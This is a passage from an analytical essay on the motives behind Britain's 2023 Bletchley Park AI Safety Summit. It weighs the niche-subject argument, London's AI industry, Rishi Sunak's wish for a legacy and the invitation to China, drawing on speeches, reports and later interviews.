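If British officials wanted a meeting that other governments would consider worth attending, they had reason to focus on severe risks from the most capable models, because no government or international body had yet held a summit on that subject. Another declaration on bias or transparency would have added little to the OECD's, and the European law would have overshadowed anything Britain said about regulation. Chatham House noted that only a few countries and laboratories were developing the most capable models and that most of the world had little insight into the work. A host could therefore offer its guests insight they lacked, and it needed only a small number of companies to cooperate.

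A narrow subject also made agreement easier. Countries that disagree about privacy, policing and free speech can still agree that AI models should not help terrorists make biological weapons. Authoritarian governments would have found it much harder to sign Johnson's proposal for technology based on freedom and pluralism. This mattered in 2023 because the British government wanted China to attend.

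A focus on frontier safety also required little of national parliaments. Governments knew so little about the risks that it was reasonable to start by studying and testing the models, and ministers who did not want to legislate could say that it was too early. Sunak made this argument at the close of the summit when, according to Bloomberg, he said that a government had to understand what the models could do before it could regulate them.

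This is a good argument, and unlike the other national-interest motives, it explains why Britain stopped proposing summits on ethics. It also fits British strengths about as well as the peers' proposal did. But it assumes that British governments look for unclaimed subjects, and their record on this is mixed. Johnson issued his invitation three months after the G20 had agreed its principles. He acknowledged the "excellent work" of the EU, the Commonwealth and the UN, but still proposed more global principles. The 2021 forum also dealt with subjects that others had already covered. Perhaps officials learnt from these efforts that general subjects attract little attention, but it is equally possible that nobody in Downing Street thought much about finding an unclaimed subject until they had to defend the 2023 summit.

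The claim that a narrow subject makes agreement easier is also only partly true. Martin found a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" at Bletchley about what the problem was. Some delegates feared human extinction, while others, notably from Meta, thought the technology largely benign. Martin placed himself between them, with those who saw many separate and manageable problems. The Declaration was also broader than the programme, and the countries may have signed it mainly because it required so little.

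### How officials defended the scope in September

The timing of the government's statements helps show where the niche argument applies. When ministers announced the summit in June, they said its subject was the most significant risks from AI, including those from frontier systems. Critics complained at the time, Chatham House recalls, that the summit added another process to an already crowded landscape, and the government answered them in September.

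On 4 September the UK government (2023) set out five objectives for the summit. It acknowledged existing work at the UN, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7, the G20, standards organisations and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of countries that supports research on responsible uses of AI. It said the summit would "build on these important initiatives" by agreeing practical steps on frontier AI. Michelle Donelan opened formal preparations that month, and Sunak's two representatives, Matt Clifford and the diplomat Jonathan Black, began talks with other countries and AI companies.

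The UK government says it published a fuller statement of the summit's scope on 25 September. It revised the statement until the eve of the summit. In the final text, the government still limited the scope to misuse and loss of control. It left other harms to other forums and said the white paper's programme would deal with them in Britain.

In the same document, officials defined AI safety broadly, as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, including psychological and economic harms, to individuals as well as to nations. By that definition, a biased hiring system is a safety problem, so ministers could have held an "AI safety summit" about present harms under the same title. They made a separate decision to exclude most present harms and justified it by pointing to other forums.

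This sequence suggests that the niche argument affected the agenda only after ministers had settled on safety. Between June and September they narrowed the agenda from the risks of AI in general to the risks of frontier AI, saying that others were dealing with the rest. No published document from the spring shows them comparing possible subjects for a summit and choosing safety because no one else had taken it, though an unpublished one may exist. The argument officials used in September is good evidence only for why they narrowed the agenda then.

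The government tried to soften the effects of the narrow scope. It sponsored four preliminary events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK, some on wider subjects such as AI for the public good. Donelan met a group of civil society organisations, and she and Clifford answered questions from the public online. In the chair's statement after the summit, the UK government recorded "substantive discussion" of the wider effects of AI on society. It also recorded the delegates' view that misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were particularly pressing.

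### Complaints about the narrow scope

These concessions did not satisfy the critics. Trade unions and campaigners called the summit a missed opportunity, and some critics objected to the word "frontier" itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quoted Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who in July had called "frontier model" an undefinable moving target that excluded existing models from governance and attention. Others suspected that AI companies liked the term because it directed regulation at future products rather than the ones they were selling.

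Strait was responding to a definition from an industry body that four AI companies had launched that month. The companies counted a model as frontier AI only if it exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, so their definition, read literally, excluded every model already on sale. The British definition also includes models that only match the most advanced ones, which resolves part of the objection. But it still excludes much simpler systems that can harm people, such as one that wrongly refuses someone a loan.

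Martin, who thought the summit a very good idea, made a different criticism. Ten or twenty years earlier, he wrote, governments had sincerely but wrongly emphasised a catastrophic "Cyber Pearl Harbor", a threat that turned out to be close to non-existent. They paid less attention to the ordinary software faults that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. He worried that governments could repeat the mistake with AI if they overemphasised extinction. He took other dangers seriously, including the misuse of AI in cyber attacks and its help with biological weapons, so his criticism applies to only part of the Bletchley agenda.

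Among Britain's allies, the United States was the most obviously uncomfortable with talk of extinction. Martin thought Kamala Harris's speech that week left no doubt that Washington cared most about practical measures, though she did not entirely dismiss existential risk. He also warned that countries such as Nigeria and Brazil would not accept a discussion that looked Anglo-American. A government that wanted only to please as many guests as possible had some reason to choose a broader subject. The British government kept to a narrow one, which suggests either that it valued distinctiveness over popularity, as the niche argument implies, or that it was seriously concerned about the risks.

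### Other subjects that Britain could have claimed

If Britain mainly needed an unclaimed subject that required no new law, it had alternatives to safety, such as the use of AI in science. The British company DeepMind had built a system that predicts the structure of proteins, and ministers had boasted of it in the 2021 strategy. They had also planned a list of problems, on subjects such as climate and health, for AI researchers around the world to work on. A summit on AI in science would have suited British strengths, offended nobody and given poorer countries an obvious reason to attend. The subject was not entirely unclaimed, since the peers had noted an "AI for Good" summit as early as 2017, but by the autumn of 2023 frontier safety was not entirely unclaimed either.

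A second possibility was for countries to discuss building and sharing computing power, since training and studying the largest models takes more than most universities or governments can afford. This topic was probably less crowded than AI for science, but it would have been expensive. Britain also had little to contribute, because in 2021 ministers were still planning to find out how much computing power the country itself needed.

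Britain could also have chosen assurance as its agenda, meaning ways for someone other than the seller to check that an AI system works as claimed. Assurance suited a government that preferred guidance to legislation and a country with many lawyers and auditors. But the international standards bodies were already doing some of this work, and the subject probably would not have drawn Elon Musk to the summit.

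None of these subjects was clearly worse than frontier safety by the niche argument's criteria, but they lacked urgency. Sunak brought company heads, ministers and a vice president to Bletchley within five months of announcing the summit, and a subject such as protein structures would not usually draw such people that quickly. Frontier safety could attract them because prominent scientists and executives had spent the spring warning of catastrophe.

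### Who made frontier safety a usable subject?

A subject that no other government has claimed is useful to a summit's host only if the guests think it important. In 2021 no government had claimed the risk from artificial general intelligence, but the subject would have been of little use to Johnson because most governments would have regarded it as science fiction. By June 2023 it was still unclaimed, as it had been for years, but it had recently become respectable, largely because of that spring's letters, articles and statements, and the chatbots that made them believable.

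The government also relied on others to define the subject. It acknowledged in its statement of scope that its definition of frontier AI built on those of "various civil society and corporate actors". After the July paper and the industry body's definition, officials could adopt a name, a rough boundary and a set of severe risks that others had already worked out. Without that work, a minister looking for a niche in 2023 would have found this one harder to recognise.

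Even if Britain was only using an opportunity, other people had helped to create it. Without the warnings and the work on frontier models, the same wish to convene could just as easily have led to a summit on AI in science, or to no summit, as was the case in 2018.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 might have alarmed governments without any advocates to interpret them, but those governments could just as well have called a summit on jobs, copyright or disinformation, which ordinary users could imagine more easily. The advocates supplied the argument that most people needed to connect a chatbot that writes essays with the loss of human control.

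### An American institute at a British summit

Britain soon faced competition in its niche from the United States. On 26 October Sunak announced what he called the world's first AI safety institute. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and on 1 November his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told the delegates at Bletchley that the United States would set up its own institute. She also said that "we will compete as nations". Harris gave her speech at a venue away from the conference, where it would get more press attention.

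Anand Menon, who directs the research group UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the Americans "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing insensitive. Officials on both sides denied any quarrel. A British official said the US government had told Britain about its institute months earlier, and that the two governments had planned for the announcement to coincide with the summit. Sunak welcomed the announcement. Martin thought the British were too gloomy about being upstaged, and that a smaller country had pushed a superpower into acting.

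If the British official was right, the government knew well before November that it would not be alone in working on frontier safety, yet it went ahead and apparently helped to arrange the announcement of the American institute. It should have been less pleased if it valued the subject only because no other government had taken it up. Its welcome fits better with wanting others to follow its example, or with believing the risks were real, since more governments would then be testing the models. Britain had also needed American approval from the start. Bloomberg noted that Sunak had sought Biden's backing for the summit in June, which made it less of an independent British initiative than the talk of leadership implied.

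## Did London's position as a technology hub call for a safety agenda?

The British government wanted AI companies to set up, hire and invest in London. That aim could have led to a summit on growth, at which ministers said little about catastrophe, or to a summit on safety, if ministers thought safety would attract the leading companies. In 2023 the few companies that built frontier models welcomed the safety agenda, while start-ups, investors and business groups were less enthusiastic.

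### What Britain had to gain

Google had recently combined its AI research in Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis and headquartered at King's Cross in London. When the UK government announced the summit on 7 June, it said that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices in May, and that Palantir, an American data company with more than 800 staff in Britain, would make the country its European headquarters for AI development. However, OpenAI (2023) announced its London office, its first outside the United States, only on 28 June, three weeks after the government's statement.

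Ministers ranked Britain third in the world for AI, behind the United States and China, but it was a distant third. American companies attracted $67.2 billion of private AI investment in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. That was 17.8 times the British total, which implies about $3.8 billion for Britain. American investment rose 22.1% from the year before, while investment in the EU and Britain together fell 14.1%.

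The jobs and output figures that ministers cited in 2023 were also out of date by the end of the year. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023*, the industry added 14,500 jobs in a year and its contribution to the economy rose by £2.1 billion, to about £5.8 billion. Revenue grew by 34%. *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* implies that revenue reached about £14.2 billion in 2023, of which companies specialising in AI earned £4.4 billion and companies that also sold other things earned the rest.

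Few of these businesses resembled OpenAI. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee counted about 3,170 AI companies in Britain. Nearly nine in ten were small or very small, and the committee thought only a small proportion were building large language models. The Greater London Authority found about 1,100 AI companies in London, most with fewer than ten employees.

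### Two ways to court the industry

If the government had judged businesses by jobs and revenue, it would have courted these smaller, more ordinary ones. They wanted customers, skilled staff, capital and cheap computing power. Talk of catastrophe would not have helped them get any of these, and it might have frightened their customers or led to rules that a company of ten people could not afford to follow. The expected result would have been a summit on investment and adoption, much like the government's first plans for the Taskforce in April.

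But ministers could also have concentrated on the few companies at the frontier. A London office of OpenAI brings researchers and prestige, and some of its staff may later start companies. The heads of these companies had just signed the statement on extinction, so a host who talked about that danger would not offend them. They might even prefer a country whose officials understood their models. Researchers who worried about AI would also have a reason to move to London if the government was hiring people to study the risks.

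A safety agenda would place little burden on the companies as long as no law followed. Sending an executive to a summit and letting officials test a model is a lighter burden than needing a licence to release one. Safety could therefore be a selling point only if the frontier companies wanted the government to take it up and ministers refrained from legislating.

### The London Tech Week speech

Five days after announcing the summit, Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, told a technology industry audience that he wanted Britain to be the best country in the world to start, grow and invest in technology businesses. He said that Britain had produced 134 unicorns (start-ups valued at over $1 billion) in a decade and attracted more technology investment than France and Germany combined. He also announced a new HSBC bank for technology companies and said that leadership was the most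 important reason to choose Britain.

He then turned to safety, arguing that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". In the same speech he called for Britain to be the geographical home of AI safety regulation, and he ended by presenting his plans for safe AI as part of his goal of making Britain the best country for technology.

This is good evidence that Sunak thought safety could help promote Britain. It is weaker evidence that he chose the subject for that reason, because he had already announced the summit, and a prime minister opening a technology conference will present any policy he has as good for business.

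The message also risked discouraging businesses from moving to the UK if they saw it as a sign of greater regulation. In *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), the law firm Stephenson Harwood interpreted the speech as a further move away from putting innovation first and towards greater regulation.

### The Royal Society speech

Sunak had dealt with that problem by 26 October, when he spoke at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, help terrorists and criminals, and, in the most extreme and unlikely case, escape human control altogether. He quoted the statement on extinction, but said that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen.

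In the same speech, he promised "not to rush to regulate". He argued that governments had to understand the models first. He also said that, as a matter of principle, ministers would always presume in favour of innovation, which he called a hallmark of the British economy.

His economic argument took only a few sentences. He said that sharing the new institute's work with the world was morally right, and that it also made economic sense because "the future of AI is safe AI". Leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment, he said, but he did not explain how. When he listed what made Britain attractive to entrepreneurs, he talked about taxes, visas, education and a supercomputer costing almost £1 billion, none of which depended on a safety agenda.

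Sunak also told his audience that a speech about the opportunities of AI would have been easy to give, and was the one he really wanted to give. He had an interest in appearing brave, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that he thought he had to balance warnings of catastrophe with good news for business, rather than seeing them as the obvious way to attract business.

Sunak's promise not to rush to regulate allowed him to warn about AI while still seeking investment. A government that thought a technology might kill large numbers of people would normally consider restricting it, and his reasons for waiting were partly commercial. The economic motive therefore explains why British policy was voluntary better than it explains why the policy focused on severe risks.

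### The frontier companies' welcome

Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic praised the summit in the June announcement. When Sunak launched AISI on 2 November, the UK government published statements welcoming it from senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Inflection and Meta. Amodei said AISI could promote independent evaluations of models. Nick Clegg of Meta was more guarded, and distinguished AI's current challenges from the possible risks of technology that did not yet exist.

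These statements are poor evidence of enthusiasm, because ministers collected them for their own press releases and few companies would refuse a prime minister a supportive quote. They do show that the largest developers were willing to be publicly associated with the agenda, which they might not have been if they had expected it to hurt their business.

It is harder to show that safety brought any of them to London. OpenAI gave the city's talent and technology ecosystem as its main reasons. It also mentioned safe AI and working with policymakers, but it describes its mission in similar terms. *OpenAI opens first international office in London*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, pointed to another advantage, which is that London is in Europe but outside the EU and its coming rules. If that mattered to OpenAI, light regulation attracted it.

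The dates are also evidence against a large effect. According to the government's own account, Anthropic opened its office before ministers announced the summit, and OpenAI must have been planning one by then. Private assurances from Downing Street may have encouraged both companies, but the public agenda came too late to have attracted them.

A safety agenda could still have helped Britain keep these companies and persuade them to expand. OpenAI later reported more than 100 staff in London and a closer partnership with AISI, which had by then been renamed. But British politicians did not always make safety their main selling point when they courted such companies. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, sent Amodei a letter in 2026 praising the city's "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment". That language is much closer to the white paper than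 to the warnings at the Royal Society.

### Start-ups, investors and open-source developers

Business groups mostly welcomed the government's plans but also asked for other kinds of support. Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, which represents British start-ups, said he was proud of AISI and in the same statement asked for help with talent, computing power and investment. The CBI (2023), a large employers' organisation, was pleased that Sunak would not rush to regulate, but wanted him to balance leadership on frontier risks with support for adopting AI. It estimated that adoption could add £38 billion to the economy by 2030.

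The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, accepted in *AI overregulation risks human progress* that specific problems would need safety measures, but warned that "fear mongering" could damage a young industry.

The strongest objections came in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, warned that large AI companies might use speculative claims of risk to obtain a "government-protected cartel". Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes models for others to use, said that weak competition policy had already left the world with one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud providers. He wanted ministers to make open innovation and competition in AI an explicit aim. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, thought big technology companies had largely shaped the narrow view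 of risk on the summit's agenda.

Developers of open models had a particular reason to worry about strict safety rules. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it or control how people use it, but a company that has released its model for anyone to download cannot. Strict rules would therefore probably be harder for open developers to meet, and might protect their larger rivals from competition. But investors in start-ups gain from light rules and established companies may gain from strict ones, so neither side's opinion of the danger was disinterested.

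These critics mainly feared the rules that might follow from talk of catastrophe, and Sunak's promise not to rush gave them some reassurance. Several open-source developers also attended the summit, including Hugging Face, Mistral, Stability AI and EleutherAI, according to the UK government's guest list. The 2023 revenue figures give no sign that the warnings damaged British AI businesses, although one year of growth cannot show whether some investors stayed away.

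### A committee that wanted more growth

The peers on the committee published their report in February 2024, after taking evidence from 41 expert witnesses. They called the summit a significant achievement, but concluded that the government had moved too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". They thought fears of existential risk were exaggerated. Their concerns went beyond growth, however, as they also wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models and thought it naive to rely on voluntary commitments.

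They supported their charge by listing changes made during 2023. In July the government disbanded the AI Council, an advisory body meant to promote the growth and adoption of AI. In September it disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. When the Taskforce became AISI in November, the work of spreading AI in public services stayed behind in the technology department. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the peers that ministers had gone into a "tunnel" of safety and security risks and were neglecting skills and adoption.

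Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, reasonably answered that the work had remained balanced even though the rhetoric had changed. Spending supports her claim. In 2023 ministers promised £900 million and then another £500 million for computing power, while AISI was to receive £100 million over two years. AISI would also have priority access to some of the new computers, so the larger sums were not only for growth. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, said he had disbanded the advisory groups to be more agile, but admitted that the tone had veered between innovation and risk.

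The committee also thought that a country needs a strong AI industry before it can lead on safety. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI, said that people often acquire the skills for safety research by working on commercial models. The Royal Academy of Engineering added that if Britain failed to become a centre for AI development, it would probably lose influence over international standards. If they were right, a government that wanted to lead on safety for commercial reasons would have done better to build up its AI industry first.

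Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce and then AISI, gave the peers a different reason for putting safety first. He said the threat to national security had a certain urgency, and that the government should address it before thinking about the opportunities. If he had seen safety mainly as a way to attract business, he could easily have told the committee so, since its members were worried about losing it. But Hogarth had been warning about AI before he took the job, so his answer is better evidence of his own motives than of Sunak's.

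### The Global Investment Summit

On 27 November, less than four weeks after Bletchley, Sunak held a summit openly aimed at attracting investment. More than 200 chief executives and investors came to Hampton Court Palace, and the King gave a reception for them afterwards. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister unveils £29.5bn of investment at historic Global Investment Summit*, they committed £29.5 billion, three times as much as at the previous summit in 2021. Most of it was for energy and infrastructure, including £10 billion from the Australian fund manager IFM and £7 billion from the Spanish power company Iberdrola.

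AI accounted for a smaller but substantial share. Microsoft pledged £2.5 billion for data centres and specialised chips, about 8% of the total. The Dutch company Yondr pledged £1 billion for a data centre in Slough, and the Ellison Institute of Technology pledged £1 billion for a campus in Oxford with its own AI computing cluster.

Ministers introduced Microsoft's pledge with the words "following the success" of the AI safety summit. They may have meant that Bletchley helped win the money, but they offered no evidence, and a company is unlikely to plan an investment of that size in under four weeks. Bletchley may still have improved Britain's reputation with Microsoft, but a summit on AI in science or public services could have done that too.

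The government therefore already had an event for attracting investors, in a format it had used two years earlier, and did not need Bletchley for that. Ministers were free to give the AI summit another subject, and attracting investment is a less plausible main reason for holding it.

London's position as a technology hub allowed a frontier-safety agenda but did not call for one. Most of the British AI industry would have gained more from a summit on growth. The agenda had some commercial appeal to the frontier companies, but only because their leaders had said the technology was dangerous. If they had all thought AI was largely benign, the view Ciaran Martin heard from Meta's delegates at Bletchley, a government courting them would have had good reason to choose another subject.

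## Did Sunak's wish for a legacy shape the agenda?

Sunak also had personal reasons for holding the summit, which commentators often treated as one. Stokel-Walker (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit appears slick*, called it the "passion project" of a prime minister who was desperate for good news before a crushing election defeat and wanted AI to be his lasting legacy. These are three separate motives: a politician can want votes without caring about AI, hope to be remembered for something voters ignore, or believe a technology is dangerous even when saying so doesn't help him. Each motive would lead an observer to expect something different.

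| Motive | Subject | Timing | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning votes | Something voters already worry about, such as jobs or hospitals | Close to a general election | Mostly at home, on publicity |
| Being remembered | Something new and large that people would associate with him | Before he left office | Heavy, on the event and on whatever would outlast him |
| Conviction about severe risks | Frontier safety | Soon after he became convinced | Heavy, including work that few people would notice |

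Of Sunak's possible motives, only a belief that AI was dangerous would directly explain why the Bletchley summit was about AI safety. That motive fits badly into the national-interest explanation, because in the spring of 2023 such a belief would most likely have come from AI safety advocates.

### A subject few voters cared about

Sunak needed votes. When the summit opened, his party was about 18 points behind Labour in the polls and had recently lost by-elections. But when he told voters in January what to judge him on, he listed inflation, growth, debt, the health service and migrants crossing the Channel in small boats, and did not mention AI.

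Sunak used the summit for party purposes. At the Conservative conference that October, he had presented himself as a leader who would break with short-term politics. A photograph in Gill, *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, shows the party's slogan, "Long-term decisions for a brighter future", behind him as he spoke about AI at the Royal Society three weeks later. Sunak (2023) used similar words in an article for the Irish Times, though few of its readers could vote for him, and again in his closing speech at Bletchley. By then he seems to have attached the phrase to most of what he did.

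In his column *Rishi Sunak’s three goals for AI summit*, Chris Smyth of The Times wrote that only one of the prime minister's aims had much to do with AI, which was to focus the world's attention on the risks. The second was to show that Britain had become a serious partner again after Brexit, and the third was "raw politics". Downing Street hoped that talking about AI would make Sunak, who was 43, look like the candidate of the future beside Keir Starmer, who was 61. Smyth doubted that it would work because he could not imagine anyone choosing a party for its protection against the "robot apocalypse".

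Any AI summit would have contrasted the two men's ages, and one on AI in hospitals would also have addressed one of Sunak's pledges. Focusing on frontier safety gave Labour something to attack. Its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, said a prime minister could not warn of such grave risks and then refuse to hurry, and Labour promised urgent rules for companies developing frontier AI.

The Institute for Government thought voters were unlikely to notice the summit's success. It added that prime-time news had mostly covered driverless cars and possible cures for cancer, and that Sunak would have counted this as a clear win. If so, he benefited most from coverage of subjects he had largely left off the agenda.

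In an interview with Elliott (2026), *Rishi Sunak On AI*, Sunak said he wished he had "spoken to the country more about the change that is coming", including what it would mean for families and public services. If he had seen AI as a way to win the election, he would probably have talked about it more at the time. The wish for votes affected how he presented the summit, but there is little sign that it affected his choice of subject.

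### What would people remember him for?

The wish for a legacy is a more plausible motive. A prime minister who expects to lose the next election has limited time to do something people will remember, which would explain why Sunak allowed only five months to prepare. The Institute for Government inferred this motive from the effort that went into the event, but that evidence is weak, since a prime minister who was frightened of AI would have worked just as hard.

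The organisers' aims are better evidence. A government insider told the Financial Times, as The Week reported, that the organisers hoped for four results, including the name of the next host. A series of summits would keep its founder's name alive longer than a single meeting would. Before the summit, the Guardian suggested that the meetings, if they continued, could be one of Sunak's most lasting legacies.

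However, a series of summits can serve as Sunak's legacy whatever the later ones are about. In 2026 he told a podcast host that he was "relatively relaxed" about each summit after Bletchley taking a different theme. He regretted that the Paris summit had moved away from security, but he was pleased above all that leaders still had a regular forum on AI. He could also have started such a forum with a summit on growth.

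Sunak also presented his other large policies of autumn 2023 as long-term decisions. He cancelled the northern part of HS2, a high-speed railway. He planned to replace A-levels, the exams that most English pupils take before university, and to stop anyone then aged 14 or under from ever legally buying cigarettes. The smoking ban resembles frontier safety, since a government acts now to prevent deaths decades later, but the railway and exam policies had nothing to do with danger. Smyth noted that Conservatives were already worried that these policies lacked a unifying theme, and he thought that adding AI would hardly help. Since Sunak looked for a legacy in railways, exams and cigarettes, he had no settled preference for warning people about catastrophe.

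### Being first, and being grave

Sunak plainly liked being first. In his closing speech he claimed that the summit was the first meeting of its kind between AI company heads and governments, and that it had produced the first international statement on the risks of AI. Wanting to be first gave him a reason to keep investment off the agenda, because Britain already held investment summits, but no reason to leave out AI in science or AI and jobs.

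The gravity of the subject probably mattered more. Few people outside business remember the investment summit later that month, whereas commentators still bring up Bletchley when they write about Sunak. He seems to have felt the appeal of that gravity himself. When he recalled meeting the heads of three AI companies in the Cabinet Room on 24 May 2023, he also spoke of his predecessors' decisions there to go to war, a comparison that a discussion of productivity would not have invited.

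A grave warning can also make a politician look foolish. In a post of September 2026, quoted in NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026), Sunak said he had worried that "loss of control" sounded like science fiction when he put it on the Bletchley agenda. He wrote this after events had made him look far-sighted, but the care he took to play down the risk at the Royal Society supports his account. Gill reported complaints about a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". According to a column in the Independent, *Sunak risked looking like a doofus*, many people predicted that nobody would come. A cautious politician thinking only of his reputation would have chosen a safer topic, although Sunak was 18 points behind in the polls and may have felt he had little reputation to lose.

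Sunak later gave another reason why a narrow safety agenda might last. On the same podcast, he said that national security can keep the support of several parties, while social questions tend to divide people along party lines. If he believed this in 2023, it best explains how his wish for a legacy could have led him to choose frontier safety over present harms, because a prime minister who expects to lose should prefer a project that his opponents will continue. Labour did keep some of his AI team after it won. But he made the remark while discussing the American reaction against AI safety under President Trump, which he could not have foreseen in 2023. Labour also supported the smoking ban he proposed that autumn, but he did not seem to choose his other policies of that period with their survival in mind.

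### An enthusiast for technology

Sunak was more interested in the technology than most prime ministers would have been. He had studied business at Stanford University, in Silicon Valley, and worked in finance for 14 years, sometimes with technology companies. Smyth described him as "deeply immersed" in the details of large language models.

This background explains why he would choose AI over a subject such as the oceans, but not why he would focus on its dangers, since technology investors are more often excited by technology than afraid of it. In 2026, Sunak said that when he took office he had been keen for Britain to position itself well on AI, which is close to the aim of the March white paper.

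His public conversation with Elon Musk on 2 November gave a similar impression. Musk told him that AI would mainly be a "force for good" but could also be "the most destructive force in history", according to GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023). The Institute for Government found Sunak "oddly deferential". He appeared on Musk's social media platform, asked Musk whether inviting China had been right, and did not challenge Musk's claims that work would become optional and that AI could replace human friendship. The Independent's columnist, who admired the summit, called the conversation a "fanboy interview" and made fun of Sunak for saying that the British should be ready to give up the security of a regular pay cheque, a message that seemed unlikely to win back voters.

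It was also an odd way for someone worried about AI to question a developer, especially one whose company, xAI, released its first model to testers that weekend. Sunak seems to have admired the people who built AI, which may have made him as ready to believe their warnings as their promises. If so, his enthusiasm helps explain the agenda, but only because some of these developers had said AI could be catastrophic.

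### Paid work for AI companies

The Institute for Government suggested after the summit that Sunak might also be thinking about his own future. Some people thought that if he lost the election he might look for work in Silicon Valley, as the former deputy prime minister Nick Clegg had done at Meta. In October 2025 Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic, whose chief executive had attended the meeting of 24 May. He took a similar role at Microsoft, which also appears in *Sunak, Rishi*, the official index of his appointments from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). At the time, ACOBA vetted the jobs that former ministers took. Its *Advice Letter* (2025) shows that his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had already sought approval for a paid post in Anthropic's external affairs team.

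Some MPs find such moves troubling. The Labour MP Alex Sobel feared that technology companies were hiring former senior politicians to weaken regulation, as Bicer (2026) reported in *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles*. That concern does not by itself show that Sunak held the summit to please future employers.

The official record gives little support for the idea that Sunak called the summit with a later job in mind. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his role at Anthropic called him the "driving force" behind the summit and accepted that some of his policies could be seen as good for such a company, but it found no suggestion that he had acted in expectation of the job. He held no one-to-one meetings with Anthropic as prime minister, and he said the company approached him only after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, a year after Bletchley. He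 is giving his pay to a charity he and his wife founded, and the committee barred him from lobbying the British government for Anthropic until two years after he left office. The committee relied largely on what Sunak and the Cabinet Office told it, and it was judging whether the job was proper, not why he had called the summit.

Politicians also don't need a record on AI safety to get this kind of work. Clegg joined Meta years before Bletchley, and George Osborne, a former chancellor, went to OpenAI. A prime minister who had held a summit on growth could probably have received similar offers.

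### What Sunak has said since

Sunak's later statements on AI have varied. In November 2025 he told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate". Olson thought his view had softened considerably since the summit, although he had also opposed hurried regulation in 2023. The following March he told chief executives that speed of adoption was "everything", and said that his work with the two companies had left him even more convinced of how quickly AI would change things (Fortune, 2026). By September he supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow the development of frontier AI, and said that voluntary testing had been right for 2023 but was no longer enough.

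Sunak could have said almost all of this out of conviction, to protect his legacy or as a paid adviser, so it is poor evidence of what he wanted in 2023. He also spoke with hindsight. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, told a parliamentary committee that November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

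Sunak gave his fullest account of why he called the summit in *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 episode of *Tools and Weapons*, the podcast presented by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He said that the three company heads came to Downing Street and told him the technology was improving faster than they had expected and carried new risks that political leaders would have to deal with during his time in office. He thought about it overnight, and the next day he told his staff that they needed to do something and bring people together. Some officials were nervous about arranging a summit on a new subject in about six months.

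Sunak says that he proposed the summit and that the executives raised the risks. Of the two earlier accounts of that meeting, one credited the executives with proposing the summit and the other credited Sunak with raising the risks. His version suits everyone involved, since it makes him look decisive and the companies look responsible, and he gave it while he was an adviser to one of the three companies and a guest of Microsoft. Still, if he had wanted all the credit, he could have claimed to have seen the danger first. If his account is roughly right, he may well have hoped to be remembered for the summit, but he took its subject from the executives.

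## Was Britain trying to be a bridge between the United States and China?

Rival powers can usually agree that they want to avoid a disaster that would hurt them both, so a government hoping to bring Washington and Beijing together would have had good reason to choose frontier safety. Of the four national-interest motives, this one fits the agenda best. The order of events is harder to reconcile with it, because ministers announced a safety summit for like-minded countries in June 2023 and confirmed only in September that they had invited China.

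### When did China enter the plan?

In its announcement of 7 June, the UK government stressed the importance of "likeminded allies and companies" in building an international framework for AI. Sunak said Britain would stand together with its allies, and he had already discussed the subject with the other G7 members. Ministers mentioned China only to say that Britain ranked third in AI, behind the United States and China.

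The next day Downing Street said only that it would invite like-minded countries. Devlin (2023), in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*, took this as a sign that China would be left out. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Commons defence committee, compared AI to nuclear power and wanted "total buy-in from the start". Alicia Kearns, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, said Britain needed to understand China's capabilities better. If Sunak meant the summit to bring Washington and Beijing together, these two well-placed Conservative MPs seem not to have known.

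The plan changed over the summer. On 10 August, the law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) still listed China's participation as an open question. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported the same month, citing British and Japanese government sources, that Britain was keen to invite China and that Japan was against it. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, visited China at the end of August, the first foreign secretary to do so in five years. He confirmed the invitation on 19 September.

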